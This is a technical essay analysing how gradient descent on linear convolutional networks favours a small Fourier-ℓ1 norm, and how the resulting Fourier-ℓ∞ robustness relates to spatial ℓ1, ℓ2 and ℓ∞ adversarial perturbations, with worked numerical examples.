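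The unitary convention makes it natural to use the same ε for Fourier-ℓ∞ and spatial ℓ∞ attacks, because the largest perturbations each allows have the same ℓ2 length. A list of d numbers, each with magnitude at most ε, has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, which it reaches when every magnitude equals ε. This holds for both pixel values and Fourier coefficients, and the transform between them preserves length. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d is 3,072, so with ε = 8/255 the largest ℓ2 length is about 1.74 in both cases.

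But the two balls contain very different perturbations. A spatial limit of 8/255 lets the attacker brighten the whole image by 8 of the 255 grey levels. With the two-dimensional transform applied to each channel, the Fourier limit allows a uniform change of only a quarter of a level, because a uniform change goes entirely into coefficient 0. However, it allows a single pixel to change by 32 × 8/255, which is slightly more than the whole range from black to white.

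One could instead match the balls by volume, as Kouni and colleagues do when they compare their ellipsoid with a norm ball. For three pixels and a limit of 1, the Fourier-ℓ∞ cylinder has volume 4π, about 12.6, and the spatial cube has volume 8. For 32 × 32 colour images, a Fourier limit of 8/255 gives the same volume as a spatial limit of about 10/255. The two matching methods roughly agree, but neither ensures that the perturbations are equally visible or equally damaging to a particular classifier. The margin ratio avoids this problem because any scaling factor cancels.

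### Clipping to valid pixel values

Like the spatial formulas, the closed form ignores the range of valid pixel values. Attack programs usually clip the perturbed image, replacing any value below 0 (black) or above 1 (white) with the nearest allowed value. If the original image is valid, clipping never increases the change to any pixel, so the perturbation stays within a spatial ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit. However, it may exceed a Fourier limit after clipping, because changing one pixel changes every Fourier coefficient.

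For the earlier example with w = (3, 2, 1, 0), label −1 and ε = 0.1, the closed form gives δ = (0.171, 0.071, 0.029, −0.071), which would raise the score by 0.683. Suppose the image has three mid-grey pixels and a black last pixel. The last pixel cannot become darker, so clipping removes its change. The score still rises by 0.683, but coefficient 0 grows from 0.1 to 0.135, which exceeds the limit ε. Shrinking the whole perturbation until it obeys the limit reduces the rise to 0.504. The best valid perturbation is (0.2, 0, 0, 0), which raises the score by 0.6. The closed form therefore overestimates how much an attacker can raise this image's score, and clipping followed by shrinking underestimates it.

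The true worst-case perturbation must satisfy both sets of limits at once. For a linear classifier, standard software can find it by solving a convex problem, but the answer depends on the image as well as on w. *Mind the box* (2021) similarly shows that, in ℓ1 attacks, the pixel range makes the steepest step less sparse, and the number of pixels changed depends on both the gradient and the image.

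An attack's success can depend heavily on whether it enforces its limits during the search or only at the end. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) modifies existing ℓ1 attacks by capping the change to any single pixel value. Imposing all the limits during the search gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping the finished perturbation to the cap. The projection is easy to compute because the ℓ1 limit, the cap and the pixel range all apply to the same coordinates. A Fourier limit and a pixel range apply to different coordinates, so an attack has to alternate between two projections or use a general solver. An attack that only clips at the end may fail because of the clipping, and its failure is then poor evidence that the classifier is robust.

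## How gradient descent on a convolutional network minimises the Fourier-ℓ1 norm

Duality gives the robust radius of any linear classifier but doesn't determine which classifier training will produce. When training adjusts w directly, one theorem determines this for a family of methods. The argument for the convolutional network needs an extra step because gradient descent changes w only indirectly.

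### Steepest descent and the norm of its steps

Steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ chooses the direction Δw that minimises

g·Δw + ½‖Δw‖²,

where g is the gradient of the loss. The first term favours steps that lower the loss, and the second makes large steps expensive. With the ℓ2 norm, the best choice is −g, which is ordinary gradient descent. With the ℓ∞ norm, the expense depends only on the weight that moves furthest, so all the others may as well move equally far, and the result is sign gradient descent. With the ℓ1 norm, it is best to spend everything on the weight with the largest gradient, which is coordinate descent.

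Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that all these methods maximise a margin. They considered steepest descent in the norm N\* on separable data, with the exponential loss and a classifier without an offset. From any starting weights, if the step sizes stay below a certain bound, the smallest score margin divided by N\*(w) approaches the largest value that any w can reach. This ratio is the robust radius in the norm N, so the classifier approaches maximal robustness to perturbations measured in N.

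The proof is short if the steps are infinitely small. Let ρ be the largest possible radius, and let u be a separator that reaches it, scaled so that N\*(u) = 1. Let m be the smallest score margin of the current w, and let L be the exponential loss.

1. The negative gradient is the sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, each weighted by its point's share of the loss. Every yᵢ(u·xᵢ) is at least ρ, so u·(−g) is at least ρL. By duality, N(g) is then at least ρL too.
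2. Steepest descent moves w at speed N(g), measured in N\*, and lowers the loss at the rate N(g)². So log(1/L) rises at the rate N(g)²/L, which is at least ρ times the speed of w.
3. The point with the smallest score margin alone contributes exp(−m) to the loss, so m is at least log(1/L). As w grows, m/N\*(w) therefore approaches a value of at least ρ, and by definition it can't exceed ρ.

The published proof handles finite steps and extends an argument that Matus Telgarsky had made for coordinate descent.

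Combining the theorem with the lemma on robust radii gives Corollary 1 of Faghri and colleagues:

| Method | Norm of the step | Direction of the step | Maximally robust to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | −g | ℓ2 perturbations |
| Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ | −sign(g) | ℓ1 perturbations |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | the weight with the largest gradient | ℓ∞ perturbations |

In the earlier example, with opposite classes at (10, 1) and (−10, −1), the negative gradient always points along (10, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent therefore moves along (10, 1), sign gradient descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (1, 0). These are the weights found earlier to be best against ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations respectively. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) calls the bias of sign gradient descent an ℓ1 margin, after the norm of the perturbation, and this agrees with the last column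 of the table.

If several classifiers tie for the largest radius, the theorem guarantees that the radius converges, but not that w converges to one of them. The bound on the step size is necessary. Without it, coordinate descent with exact line search, which always takes the step that lowers the loss most, can take arbitrarily long steps and approach a suboptimal direction.

The type of loss matters even more. With the squared loss, which reaches its minimum at finite weights, Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm on two data points and found that the final weights depended on the step size. Even as the step size approached zero, the weights did not approach the solution nearest to the starting point in that norm. With the exponential loss, the weights grow forever and the early steps stop affecting their direction. AdaGrad, which scales each weight's steps by a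 running record of its past gradients, is an exception because that record stays bounded, so the starting weights and step size still affect the direction. The table therefore has no row for AdaGrad. Adam's direction depends partly on its learning-rate schedule.

### Convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients

Now let a two-layer linear convolutional network have a filter f and final weights v, each as long as the input. With the scaling factor 1/√d in the convolution, the network's overall weights satisfy

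ŵ[k] = f̂[k] · v̂[k]

at every frequency k. Each frequency therefore has its own pair of parameters, one in each layer, and no pair affects any other frequency's coefficient.

A given w can come from many different pairs of layers. How small can the parameters be? The unitary transform preserves length, so the total squared length ‖f‖₂² + ‖v‖₂² is the sum of |f̂[k]|² + |v̂[k]|² over all frequencies. For any two numbers a and b,

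|a|² + |b|² ≥ 2|a|·|b|,

because the difference between the two sides is (|a| − |b|)². The two sides are equal when |a| = |b|. The cheapest way to produce ŵ[k] is thus to give each layer a coefficient of magnitude √|ŵ[k]|, at a cost of 2|ŵ[k]|. Real filters can do this at all frequencies at once, because the split treats k and its partner d − k alike. The lowest total cost is

2 · Σ|ŵ[k]|,

which is twice the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w.

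The two-pixel network from the first section had the filter (2, 1) and final weights (3, 1). With the scaling factor included, w is (7, 5)/√2 and its Fourier coefficients are 6 and 1. The squares of the parameters sum to 4 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 15. The smallest possible sum for a network with the same w is 2(6 + 1) = 14, reached when both layers are about (2.44, 1.02).

Suppose instead that the first layer is fully connected, so that w = Av for an unrestricted matrix A. The length of Av is at most the length of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) times the length of v, so by the same inequality the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 2‖w‖₂. Gunasekar and colleagues show that with L layers the minimum is L‖w‖₂^(2/L). This always increases with ‖w‖₂, so depth doesn't change which separator minimises it. Any rotation of the input can be offset by changing A without increasing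 its length, so no coordinates are special in a fully connected network. The Fourier coordinates are special in a convolutional network because a convolution acts on each frequency separately.

The Fourier transform in effect turns the convolutional network into a "diagonal" network, which multiplies each coordinate by one number per layer. If a network did this to the pixels themselves, the smallest possible sum of squared weights would be 2‖w‖₁, and minimising ‖w‖₁ gives robustness to spatial ℓ∞ perturbations.

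### Why gradient descent finds the cheap solution

Comparing the smallest squared parameter length needed for each classifier suggests which one gradient descent will approach, but doesn't prove it. For any network whose score is a homogeneous polynomial of its parameters, meaning that doubling all the parameters multiplies every score by the same fixed factor, Gunasekar and colleagues showed under convergence assumptions that the parameters approach a stationary point, where no small change satisfying the constraints reduces the squared length to first order. A stationary point may not have the smallest squared length, and a stationary point for the parameters may not give a stationary point for w. They therefore proved the convolutional result separately, by following each frequency during training.

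Let z be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to w. In a step of size η,

- f̂[k] changes by η · ẑ[k] · conj(v̂[k]), and
- v̂[k] changes by η · ẑ[k] · conj(f̂[k]).

Each Fourier coefficient grows in proportion to its counterpart in the other layer, so growth compounds at a rate set by |ẑ[k]|. Gradient descent on w directly would instead add ηẑ[k] at each step, regardless of the size of ŵ[k].

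Because growth compounds, a frequency with a smaller |ẑ[k]| falls behind one with a larger |ẑ[k]| by a factor that grows without limit. Meanwhile, the exponential loss gives almost all the weight in z to the training points with the smallest score margin. In the limit, w contains only the frequencies where |ẑ[k]| is largest, and its phases there match those of ẑ.

Any separator with these properties has the smallest possible Fourier-ℓ1 norm. To see this, scale w so that its smallest score margin is 1, and scale z so that its largest coefficient has magnitude 1. Then z is a sum of terms αᵢyᵢxᵢ over the points whose score margin is exactly 1, with no αᵢ negative. For any rival w′ whose score margins are all at least 1,

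‖ŵ′‖₁ ≥ w′·z ≥ Σαᵢ = w·z = ‖ŵ‖₁.

The first step follows from the Fourier duality. The second holds because w′·z is the sum of the rival's score margins, each weighted by its αᵢ. The last holds because, wherever ŵ is nonzero, ẑ has magnitude 1 and its phase matches that of ŵ.

In the example with (10, 1) and (−10, −1), the vector yx has Fourier coefficients 11/√2 and 9/√2. Direct gradient descent on w keeps both frequencies in the ratio 11 to 9, which gives (10, 1). In the convolutional network, the first frequency comes to dominate, so the direction of w approaches (1, 1). If both layers start with coefficients of 1, the second coefficient grows as the 9/11 power of the first, so its share of the total slowly falls to zero. The Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of (1, 1) is 11/√2, about 7.78, compared with 7.14 for (10, 1). Sign gradient descent also finds (1, 1), but only because the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of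 two pixels is √2 times the ℓ∞ norm.

### The assumptions of the convolutional theorem

The theorem covers almost all separable datasets and almost all starting weights. The exceptions include networks in which both layers start with a zero coefficient at the same frequency, because compound growth can't start from zero. The steps must be small enough for the local curvature of the loss. The theorem also assumes four things about the course of training:

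1. The loss goes to zero.
2. The parameters converge in direction, and the resulting w classifies every training point correctly with a positive score margin.
3. The phase of every Fourier coefficient of w converges, even where the coefficient's share of the total vanishes.
4. The gradient of the loss with respect to w converges in direction.

Later work has proved much of this. According to *Watch Your Step*, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in 2019 that the loss of a homogeneous network, such as a linear convolutional one, goes to zero once the network has classified the training data correctly. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) proves that under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the parameters converge in direction and the gradient with respect to them approaches the same direction. This nearly proves the fourth assumption.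 At the frequencies that w uses in the limit, dividing the gradient by the other layer's coefficient recovers the direction of ẑ, but at the unused frequencies this would mean dividing zero by zero.

*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) closes this gap for gradient flow. It treats fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks as cases of one tensor model, and proves the convolutional result without the standard convergence assumptions. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) had already proved that for fully connected linear networks the loss goes to zero and, with the logistic loss, w converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. They proved similar results for gradient descent with particular decreasing step sizes.

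The restrictions on the network are harder to remove. The theorem requires a single full-width filter per convolutional layer, circular convolution, one output and no offset. Gunasekar and colleagues write that the result extends directly to two-dimensional images, and they expect similar behaviour if the convolution pads the image edges with zeros instead of wrapping around. They also expect the logistic loss to give the same limit as the exponential loss they analysed.

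When the filters are narrow, the penalty on w is no longer 2Σ|ŵ[k]|. A filter three pixels wide, for example, has only three free parameters, so it can't set the magnitude of each Fourier coefficient separately. The general result about stationary points of the parameters still applies, but it doesn't give the new penalty.

Having several outputs would probably change the bias too. In a fully connected network with several outputs and two layers, gradient descent favours an overall weight matrix with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. With a single layer, it favours a small sum of squared entries.

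The calculation for gradient descent doesn't apply to sign gradient descent on the same network, because the Fourier transform preserves a filter's ℓ2 norm but not its ℓ∞ norm.

### Maximal robustness in the Fourier norm

Corollary 2 of Faghri and colleagues combines the convolutional theorem with the duality of the two Fourier norms. Under the conditions of the theorem, for almost all separable datasets, gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network converges in direction to a w with the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of any hyperplane through the origin. The radius depends continuously on the direction of w, so it approaches this maximum as training continues.

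### Why the duality stops at two layers

In a network with L layers, L − 1 of them convolutional, ŵ[k] is a product of L coefficients. The cheapest split again makes them equal in magnitude, and the lowest total cost is

L · Σ|ŵ[k]|^(2/L).

For L above 2, reducing this means reducing the ℓ(2/L) quasi-norm of ŵ, which is (Σ|ŵ[k]|^(2/L))^(L/2). This quasi-norm favours sparse ŵ more strongly as L grows. It is not a norm because it can violate the triangle inequality.

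The link to robustness fails here because the quasi-norm cannot measure the most that an attacker could change a classifier's score. With three layers, the classifiers with Fourier coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a quasi-norm of 1, but their average, (½, ½), has a quasi-norm of √2, about 1.41. If the quasi-norm did measure the largest change some attacker could make, that attacker could change the score of either original classifier by at most 1. Any perturbation changes the average classifier's score by the average of its effects on the other two, so the attacker could change that score by at most 1 as well, not 1.41.

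The argument holds for any set of allowed perturbations, because the worst-case change in a linear score is always a convex function of w and the quasi-norm is not convex. An increasing function of the quasi-norm isn't convex either, because its value at the average of the two classifiers is still larger than its value at either one.

A second problem is that Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that a deeper network approaches a stationary point of the quasi-norm problem. For two layers, the optimality conditions require |ẑ[k]| ≤ 1 at the unused frequencies, so a solution cannot leave out a useful one. For deeper networks, the quasi-norm rises infinitely steeply from zero, so stationarity imposes no condition where ŵ[k] is zero.

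In the two-point example, a three-layer network therefore has stationary points along both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first has the best Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, 7.78. The second has a radius of 9/√2, about 6.36, for a margin ratio of 1.22. If all three layers start with the same positive coefficients and the steps are infinitely small, each layer's coefficient at a frequency grows in proportion to its own square. Training then converges to (1, −1) if the starting coefficient at the second frequency is more than 11/9 times the one at the first. A two-layer network with the same starting coefficients would eventually converge to (1, 1).

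Some inequalities still relate the quasi-norm to the Fourier-ℓ1 norm. If s of the coefficients of ŵ are nonzero, then

‖ŵ‖₁ ≤ ‖ŵ‖_(2/L) ≤ s^(L/2 − 1) · ‖ŵ‖₁.

The left-hand inequality means that the smallest score margin divided by the quasi-norm is a lower bound on the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius. This bound holds for any classifier, whether or not training has reached a stationary point, but it may be far below the true radius.

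The right-hand inequality limits how much robustness a deeper network could lose if it reached the global minimum of the quasi-norm. Suppose the separator with the smallest Fourier-ℓ1 norm has s nonzero coefficients. The global minimiser's quasi-norm is no larger than that separator's, so the minimiser's Fourier-ℓ1 norm is at most s^(L/2 − 1) times the smallest possible, and its margin ratio has the same bound. With nine nonzero coefficients, the bound is 3 for three layers and 9 for four. If all 784 frequencies of a small image are in use, the bound for three layers is 28, which is a weak guarantee. The bound may fail at a stationary point that isn't the global minimum.

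### A vanishing penalty selects the same classifier

Adding a penalty to the loss can also keep the norm small. Saharon Rosset, Ji Zhu and Trevor Hastie proved in 2004 that minimising the loss plus λ times an ℓp norm of w leads to the classifier with the largest margin as λ goes to zero. Faghri and colleagues observe that the proof uses only the convexity of the norm. They conclude in their Corollary 3 that, on separable data, minimising the loss plus λN\*(w) as λ goes to zero gives a maximally robust classifier for perturbations measured in N.

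A version with a fixed budget shows why. Minimise the exponential loss over all w with N\*(w) ≤ c, and let ρ be the best possible radius. Some classifier within the budget gives all n training points score margins of at least cρ, so the lowest loss is at most n·exp(−cρ). The minimiser's smallest score margin m must then satisfy exp(−m) ≤ n·exp(−cρ), which means m ≥ cρ − log n. Its robust radius is therefore at least

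ρ − (log n)/c.

With 100 training points, a budget of 46 is enough to bring the radius within about 0.1 of the best. The argument also holds if the classifier has an offset that the budget doesn't restrict, so it isn't limited to hyperplanes through the origin.

A vanishing Fourier-ℓ1 penalty on an ordinary linear classifier without an offset thus gives the same radius as Corollary 2, with no convolution and no assumptions about how training proceeds. The optimisation problem is also convex. Because the penalty has no gradient where a Fourier coefficient is zero, Faghri and colleagues used a proximal method, which alternates gradient steps on the loss with a separate step that shrinks the norm. The theorem does not cover the ℓ(2/L) quasi-norms because they are not convex.

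Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared length of all the parameters, links the explicit and implicit ways of minimising the norm. In the two-layer convolutional network, the smallest squared length of any parameters that produce a given w is 2‖ŵ‖₁. At the global minimum, weight decay of strength λ is therefore exactly equivalent to a Fourier-ℓ1 penalty of strength 2λ on w.

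## What a large Fourier margin implies for spatial ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations

Under the conditions of Corollary 2, the two-layer convolutional network reaches the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ radius that the training data allow. But most attackers are limited in how much they can change the pixels, and the fourth step of the argument is to expect the network to do badly against them. Inequalities between the norms give the worst case, but the network's actual robustness to these attacks depends on the training data.

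### What a Fourier radius guarantees in the pixels

If a linear classifier has Fourier-ℓ∞ radius ε, a spatial perturbation cannot change its prediction when every Fourier coefficient of the perturbation is smaller than ε in magnitude. The guaranteed radius in spatial ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ therefore depends on how large a Fourier coefficient can be for a perturbation of a given norm.

- Each coefficient is a sum of the pixel changes, each multiplied by a complex number of magnitude 1/√d. No coefficient can therefore exceed ‖δ‖₁/√d.
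- The transform preserves ℓ2 length, and one coefficient cannot be longer than the whole list. No coefficient can therefore exceed ‖δ‖₂.
- If no pixel changes by more than t, the ℓ2 length is at most t√d, and no coefficient can exceed that either.

The classifier therefore has an ℓ1 radius of at least ε√d, an ℓ2 radius of at least ε and an ℓ∞ radius of at least ε/√d. These guarantees are the best possible in general, because changing one pixel makes every coefficient equal to ‖δ‖₁/√d in magnitude, and changing all pixels by the same amount puts the perturbation's entire ℓ2 norm into coefficient 0.

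For three pixels, we can picture the guarantees as the largest shapes that fit inside the Fourier-ℓ∞ cylinder, which has length 2 and radius √2. The largest ball has radius 1 and touches the two flat ends. The largest octahedron has its corners on the rims, √3 from the centre. The largest cube has half-width 1/√3, with two opposite corners at the centres of the flat ends.

The Fourier radius also bounds the spatial radii from above. Some perturbation with Fourier-ℓ∞ norm ε brings a training point to the boundary. It has d Fourier coefficients of magnitude at most ε, so its spatial ℓ2 norm is at most ε√d. Its spatial ℓ∞ norm cannot exceed its ℓ2 norm, and its spatial ℓ1 norm is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm, so at most εd.

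| Spatial norm | Lower limit on the radius | Upper limit on the radius | Range for 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε√d | εd | 28ε to 784ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | ε√d | ε to 28ε |
| ℓ∞ | ε/√d | ε√d | ε/28 to 28ε |

These ranges are wide, but two measured radii can constrain a third much more tightly than one can. For a similar purpose, *Provable Robustness against All Adversarial ℓp-Perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) uses the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii together to bound the radii in between, because the bounds from standard norm inequalities depend on the input dimension. For a linear classifier, a short version of this idea uses the inequality ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁·‖w‖∞. Dividing the squared score margin by both sides shows that the ℓ2 radius is at least the square root of the ℓ1 radius times the ℓ∞ radius.

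*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) illustrates how much the relationship between robustness in different norms depends on the data. It plots the share of inputs that perturbations of each size can turn into errors, with a separate curve for each norm. In one two-dimensional example, the curves touch at some points and differ at others by a factor of √d, the largest possible. In another, the curves for all three norms are similar throughout.

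### Perturbations of a few pixels

After stating Corollary 2, Faghri and colleagues correctly observe that any perturbation that fools the network must have at least one Fourier coefficient larger than the network's radius ε. They add that perturbations with a small spatial ℓ1 norm, which change only a few pixels, satisfy this condition, but the ℓ1 inequality above implies the opposite. A perturbation with a small ℓ1 norm has even smaller Fourier coefficients, and none can reach ε until the ℓ1 norm reaches ε√d.

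A perturbation that changes few pixels can still have a large ℓ1 norm. If a single pixel changes by more than ε√d, all of the perturbation's Fourier coefficients exceed ε in magnitude. But if pixel values are limited to a range of 1 from black to white, changing m pixels gives an ℓ1 norm of at most m, so an attacker must change at least ε√d pixels to reach a Fourier radius of ε. For an image of 784 pixels and a radius of 0.5, the minimum is 14 pixels, each changed by the full range.

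A perturbation confined to a few pixels needs a large ℓ2 length to reach a given limit on its Fourier coefficients. If it changes m of the d pixels, its largest coefficient is at most √(m/d) times its ℓ2 length. Changing four of 784 pixels with a total ℓ2 length of 1 gives coefficients no larger than 0.071, whereas a uniform change of the same length across all the pixels gives a coefficient of 1.

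A perturbation with one Fourier coefficient larger than ε is also not enough to fool the classifier. If the weights are all equal, the classifier responds only to overall brightness, so adding any amount of a striped pattern with mean zero doesn't change the score.

So, given the ℓ1 guarantee, the network should resist few-pixel attacks comparatively well. The expectation that it is fragile has to be based on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations.

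### The largest possible loss

The table of ranges also bounds the margin ratio. Let ρ be the largest Fourier-ℓ∞ radius that any linear classifier reaches on the data. The convolutional network reaches ρ in the limit, so its ℓ2 radius is at least ρ. Any other linear classifier has a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of at most ρ, so its ℓ2 radius is at most ρ√d. The network's ℓ2 margin ratio is therefore at most √d. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the network's radius is at least ρ/√d and any other linear classifier's is at most ρ√d, so the ratio is at most d. For ℓ1 perturbations, the ratio is at most √d.

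These bounds hold only if the network is compared with classifiers of the same kind. Corollary 2 covers only hyperplanes through the origin, and a classifier with a free offset could exceed the bounds. The examples below therefore use a training point x with label +1 and the point −x with label −1. By symmetry the best offset is then zero, and the best radius in any norm is the size of x in that norm.

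A ratio of √d, the upper end of the bound, would mean that training had produced a network with the best possible Fourier radius but an ℓ2 radius no better than that of random weights. If the weights point in a random direction, x is typically around ‖x‖₂/√d from the boundary, while the best possible radius is ‖x‖₂. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for convolutional networks with random weights, smooth nonlinearities and a fixed number of layers. If most entries of the input are not close to zero, a perturbation of length around ‖x‖₂/√d changes the network's answer, and a single gradient step finds one with probability at least 0.95.

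### An example with mild fragility

With four pixels and x = (3, 1, 1, 1), the Fourier coefficients of x are also 3, 1, 1 and 1, since coefficient 0 is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 and each of the others is (3 − 1)/2. The largest possible radii are the norms of x, which are 3 in Fourier-ℓ∞, 6 in ℓ1, √12 ≈ 3.46 in ℓ2, and 3 in ℓ∞.

Minimising the Fourier-ℓ1 norm means using the frequency that raises the score most per unit of weight. A unit of weight in coefficient 0 adds 3 to the score of x, and a unit anywhere else adds at most 1, so the convolutional network converges to the direction (1, 1, 1, 1). These weights give x a score of 6 and have a Fourier-ℓ1 norm of 2, so the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is 6/2 = 3. Their ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms are 1, 2 and 4, so the radii against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations are 6, 3 and 1.5.

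A fully connected linear network minimises the ℓ2 norm and converges to (3, 1, 1, 1), which gives x a score of 12. Coordinate descent applied directly to w minimises the ℓ1 norm and uses only the first pixel, which gives x a score of 3. Repeating the calculation for both weight vectors completes the table.

| Norm that the weights minimise | Direction of the weights | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
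|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-ℓ1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 3.46 | 2 |
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The convolutional network's ℓ2 radius is only 13 per cent below the best, a margin ratio of 1.15. Its ℓ∞ ratio is 2, because an attacker can bring the total brightness to zero by lowering every pixel by 1.5. The network is optimal against ℓ1 perturbations and tolerates ones 1.5 times as large as the fully connected network does.

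No classifier in the table is best in every norm. The fully connected network has a ratio of 1.5 in each norm other than its own. The classifier that is best against ℓ∞ perturbations has a ratio of 2 in both Fourier-ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and the same ℓ2 radius as the convolutional network. So if the convolutional network is fragile to ℓ2 perturbations on these data, this classifier is too.

The ℓ1 radius is optimal partly by luck, because every pixel of x has the same sign and equal weights therefore sum the pixels to the full ℓ1 norm of x. If x is instead (−0.9, 1, 1, 1), coefficient 0 is still the largest, at 1.05 against 0.95 for the others, and the network again converges to equal weights. The negative pixel now lowers the score to 2.1, while the best ℓ1 radius is 3.9. The margin ratios are about 1.9 in all three spatial norms, against an ℓ1 bound of √d = 2.

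### An example with severe fragility

Now let x have 1,024 pixels, each equal to 0.001, with 1 added at a single pixel. The image is a bright dot on a nearly grey background. The dot contributes 1/32, or about 0.031, to every Fourier coefficient. The background contributes only to coefficient 0, where its values sum to 1.024 before scaling, slightly more than the dot. Coefficient 0 is therefore about 0.063, twice as large as any other, and the network again converges to equal weights.

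| Norm that the weights minimise | What the classifier uses | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-ℓ1 | Overall brightness | 0.063 | 2.02 | 0.063 | 0.0020 |
| ℓ2 | Mostly the dot | 0.031 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ℓ1 | Only the dot | 0.031 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The convolutional network's margin ratio is about 16 in ℓ2 and 506 in ℓ∞. An attacker can reach the boundary by lowering every pixel by 0.002, which leaves the dot almost unchanged. The network loses robustness in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but its Fourier-ℓ∞ and ℓ1 radii are twice those of the other two classifiers.

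The ratios grow towards the limits of 32 and 1,024 as the background becomes fainter. With a background of 0.00001, they are about 31.7 and 1,014. Coefficient 0 is then only 1 per cent larger than the others, but in the limit of endless training all of the weight goes to the largest coefficient, however small the difference. Because the ratios can come arbitrarily close to these limits, the bounds √d and d cannot be made smaller in general.

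If the background is −0.001 instead, it nearly cancels the dot's contribution to coefficient 0, and the other 1,023 frequencies tie for the largest magnitude. Many classifiers then have the best Fourier radius. If both layers start with the same positive coefficient at every frequency, the tied frequencies grow together and the weights converge to the dot minus its mean. The ℓ∞ margin ratio is then about 2, and the ℓ2 ratio is 1.00 to two decimal places, so changing the background by 0.002 has removed nearly all of the ℓ2 fragility.

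### What "fragile" should mean

The two examples end with the same weights up to scale. These equal weights are nearly optimal against ℓ2 perturbations of (3, 1, 1, 1) but very poor against ℓ2 perturbations of the dot. Fragility to spatial perturbations therefore depends on the data, even when the architecture and trained weights are fixed.

Comparing a classifier's radii with each other doesn't reveal fragility either. In both examples, the network's spatial radii are the smallest that its Fourier radius permits: ε√d in ℓ1, ε in ℓ2 and ε/√d in ℓ∞. Yet the ℓ2 margin ratio is 1.15 in one example and 16 in the other, because the examples differ in how much better another classifier could do. A small ℓ∞ radius can just mean that the classes are close together in ℓ∞.

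David Donoho and Philip Stark proved in 1989 that for any nonzero list of d numbers, the number of nonzero entries times the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients is at least d. Wigderson and Wigderson (2020), in *The uncertainty principle*, derive this and many related theorems from the inequality between a list's ℓ1 norm and its largest Fourier coefficient. A classifier that uses s frequencies must therefore place weight on at least d/s pixels, and an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all of them. The inequalities above imply that the classifier's ℓ∞ radius is at most √(s/d) times its ℓ2 radius. With nine frequencies and 784 pixels, this factor is about a tenth.

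This reasoning correctly predicts a small ℓ∞ radius, but it does not cover the alternatives. If x is the same at every pixel, the network uses a single frequency, spreads its weight over all the pixels, and is still optimal in all four norms.

Duality and the training theorem together allow margin ratios from 1 to √d in ℓ2 and from 1 to d in ℓ∞, so a claim of fragility has to specify both the norm and the data. The fourth link is false as a general statement about linear convolutional networks.

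### How the spectrum of the data decides the outcome

For a pair of points x and −x, the ℓ2 margin ratio has a simple formula. Suppose one wave is stronger in x than all others, and let q be its share of the squared length of x, counting a coefficient and its mirror image together. In the limit, the network responds only to this wave. An ℓ2 attacker can reach the boundary by removing the wave from x, which takes a perturbation of length √q·‖x‖₂. Since the best possible radius is ‖x‖₂, the margin ratio is

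1/√q.

In the four-pixel example, coefficient 0 holds 9 of the 12 units of squared length, so q is 75 per cent and the ratio is 1.15. For the dot with the faint background, q is 0.4 per cent. The ratio exceeds 2 only when the strongest wave holds less than a quarter of the squared length, and exceeds 10 only when it holds less than 1 per cent.

When the strongest coefficient is the one for overall brightness, the attacker subtracts the mean of x from every pixel, so the ℓ∞ ratio is the largest absolute pixel value in x divided by the absolute value of the mean. This ratio is 3/1.5 in the first example and 1.001/0.00198 in the second.

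Fragility is thus mild when the classes differ by something broad that one wave describes well, such as a change in lighting or a regular texture. It is severe when they differ by a detail confined to a few pixels, because the energy of such a detail is spread over many frequencies. Differences with no pattern have a similar effect. If each of 1,024 pixels in x is +1 or −1 at random, the strongest wave typically holds a little over 1 per cent of the squared length. The ℓ2 ratio is then about 9 and the ℓ1 ratio about 12, so even the resistance to ℓ1 perturbations is far from optimal on such data.

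With many training points there is no such formula, but a simple calculation gives an upper bound. Let w₂ be the separator with the largest ℓ2 radius, which any program for training support vector machines can find. The convolutional network's ℓ2 radius is at least the best Fourier radius, and the Fourier radius of w₂ cannot exceed that. The network's ℓ2 margin ratio is therefore at most

‖ŵ₂‖₁/‖w₂‖₂.

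This bound is at most √s if w₂ uses s frequencies. It can be far below √d when a few frequencies dominate w₂, and computing it doesn't require training a convolutional network. The bound isn't tight. In the four-pixel example it gives 1.73, but the true ratio is 1.15.

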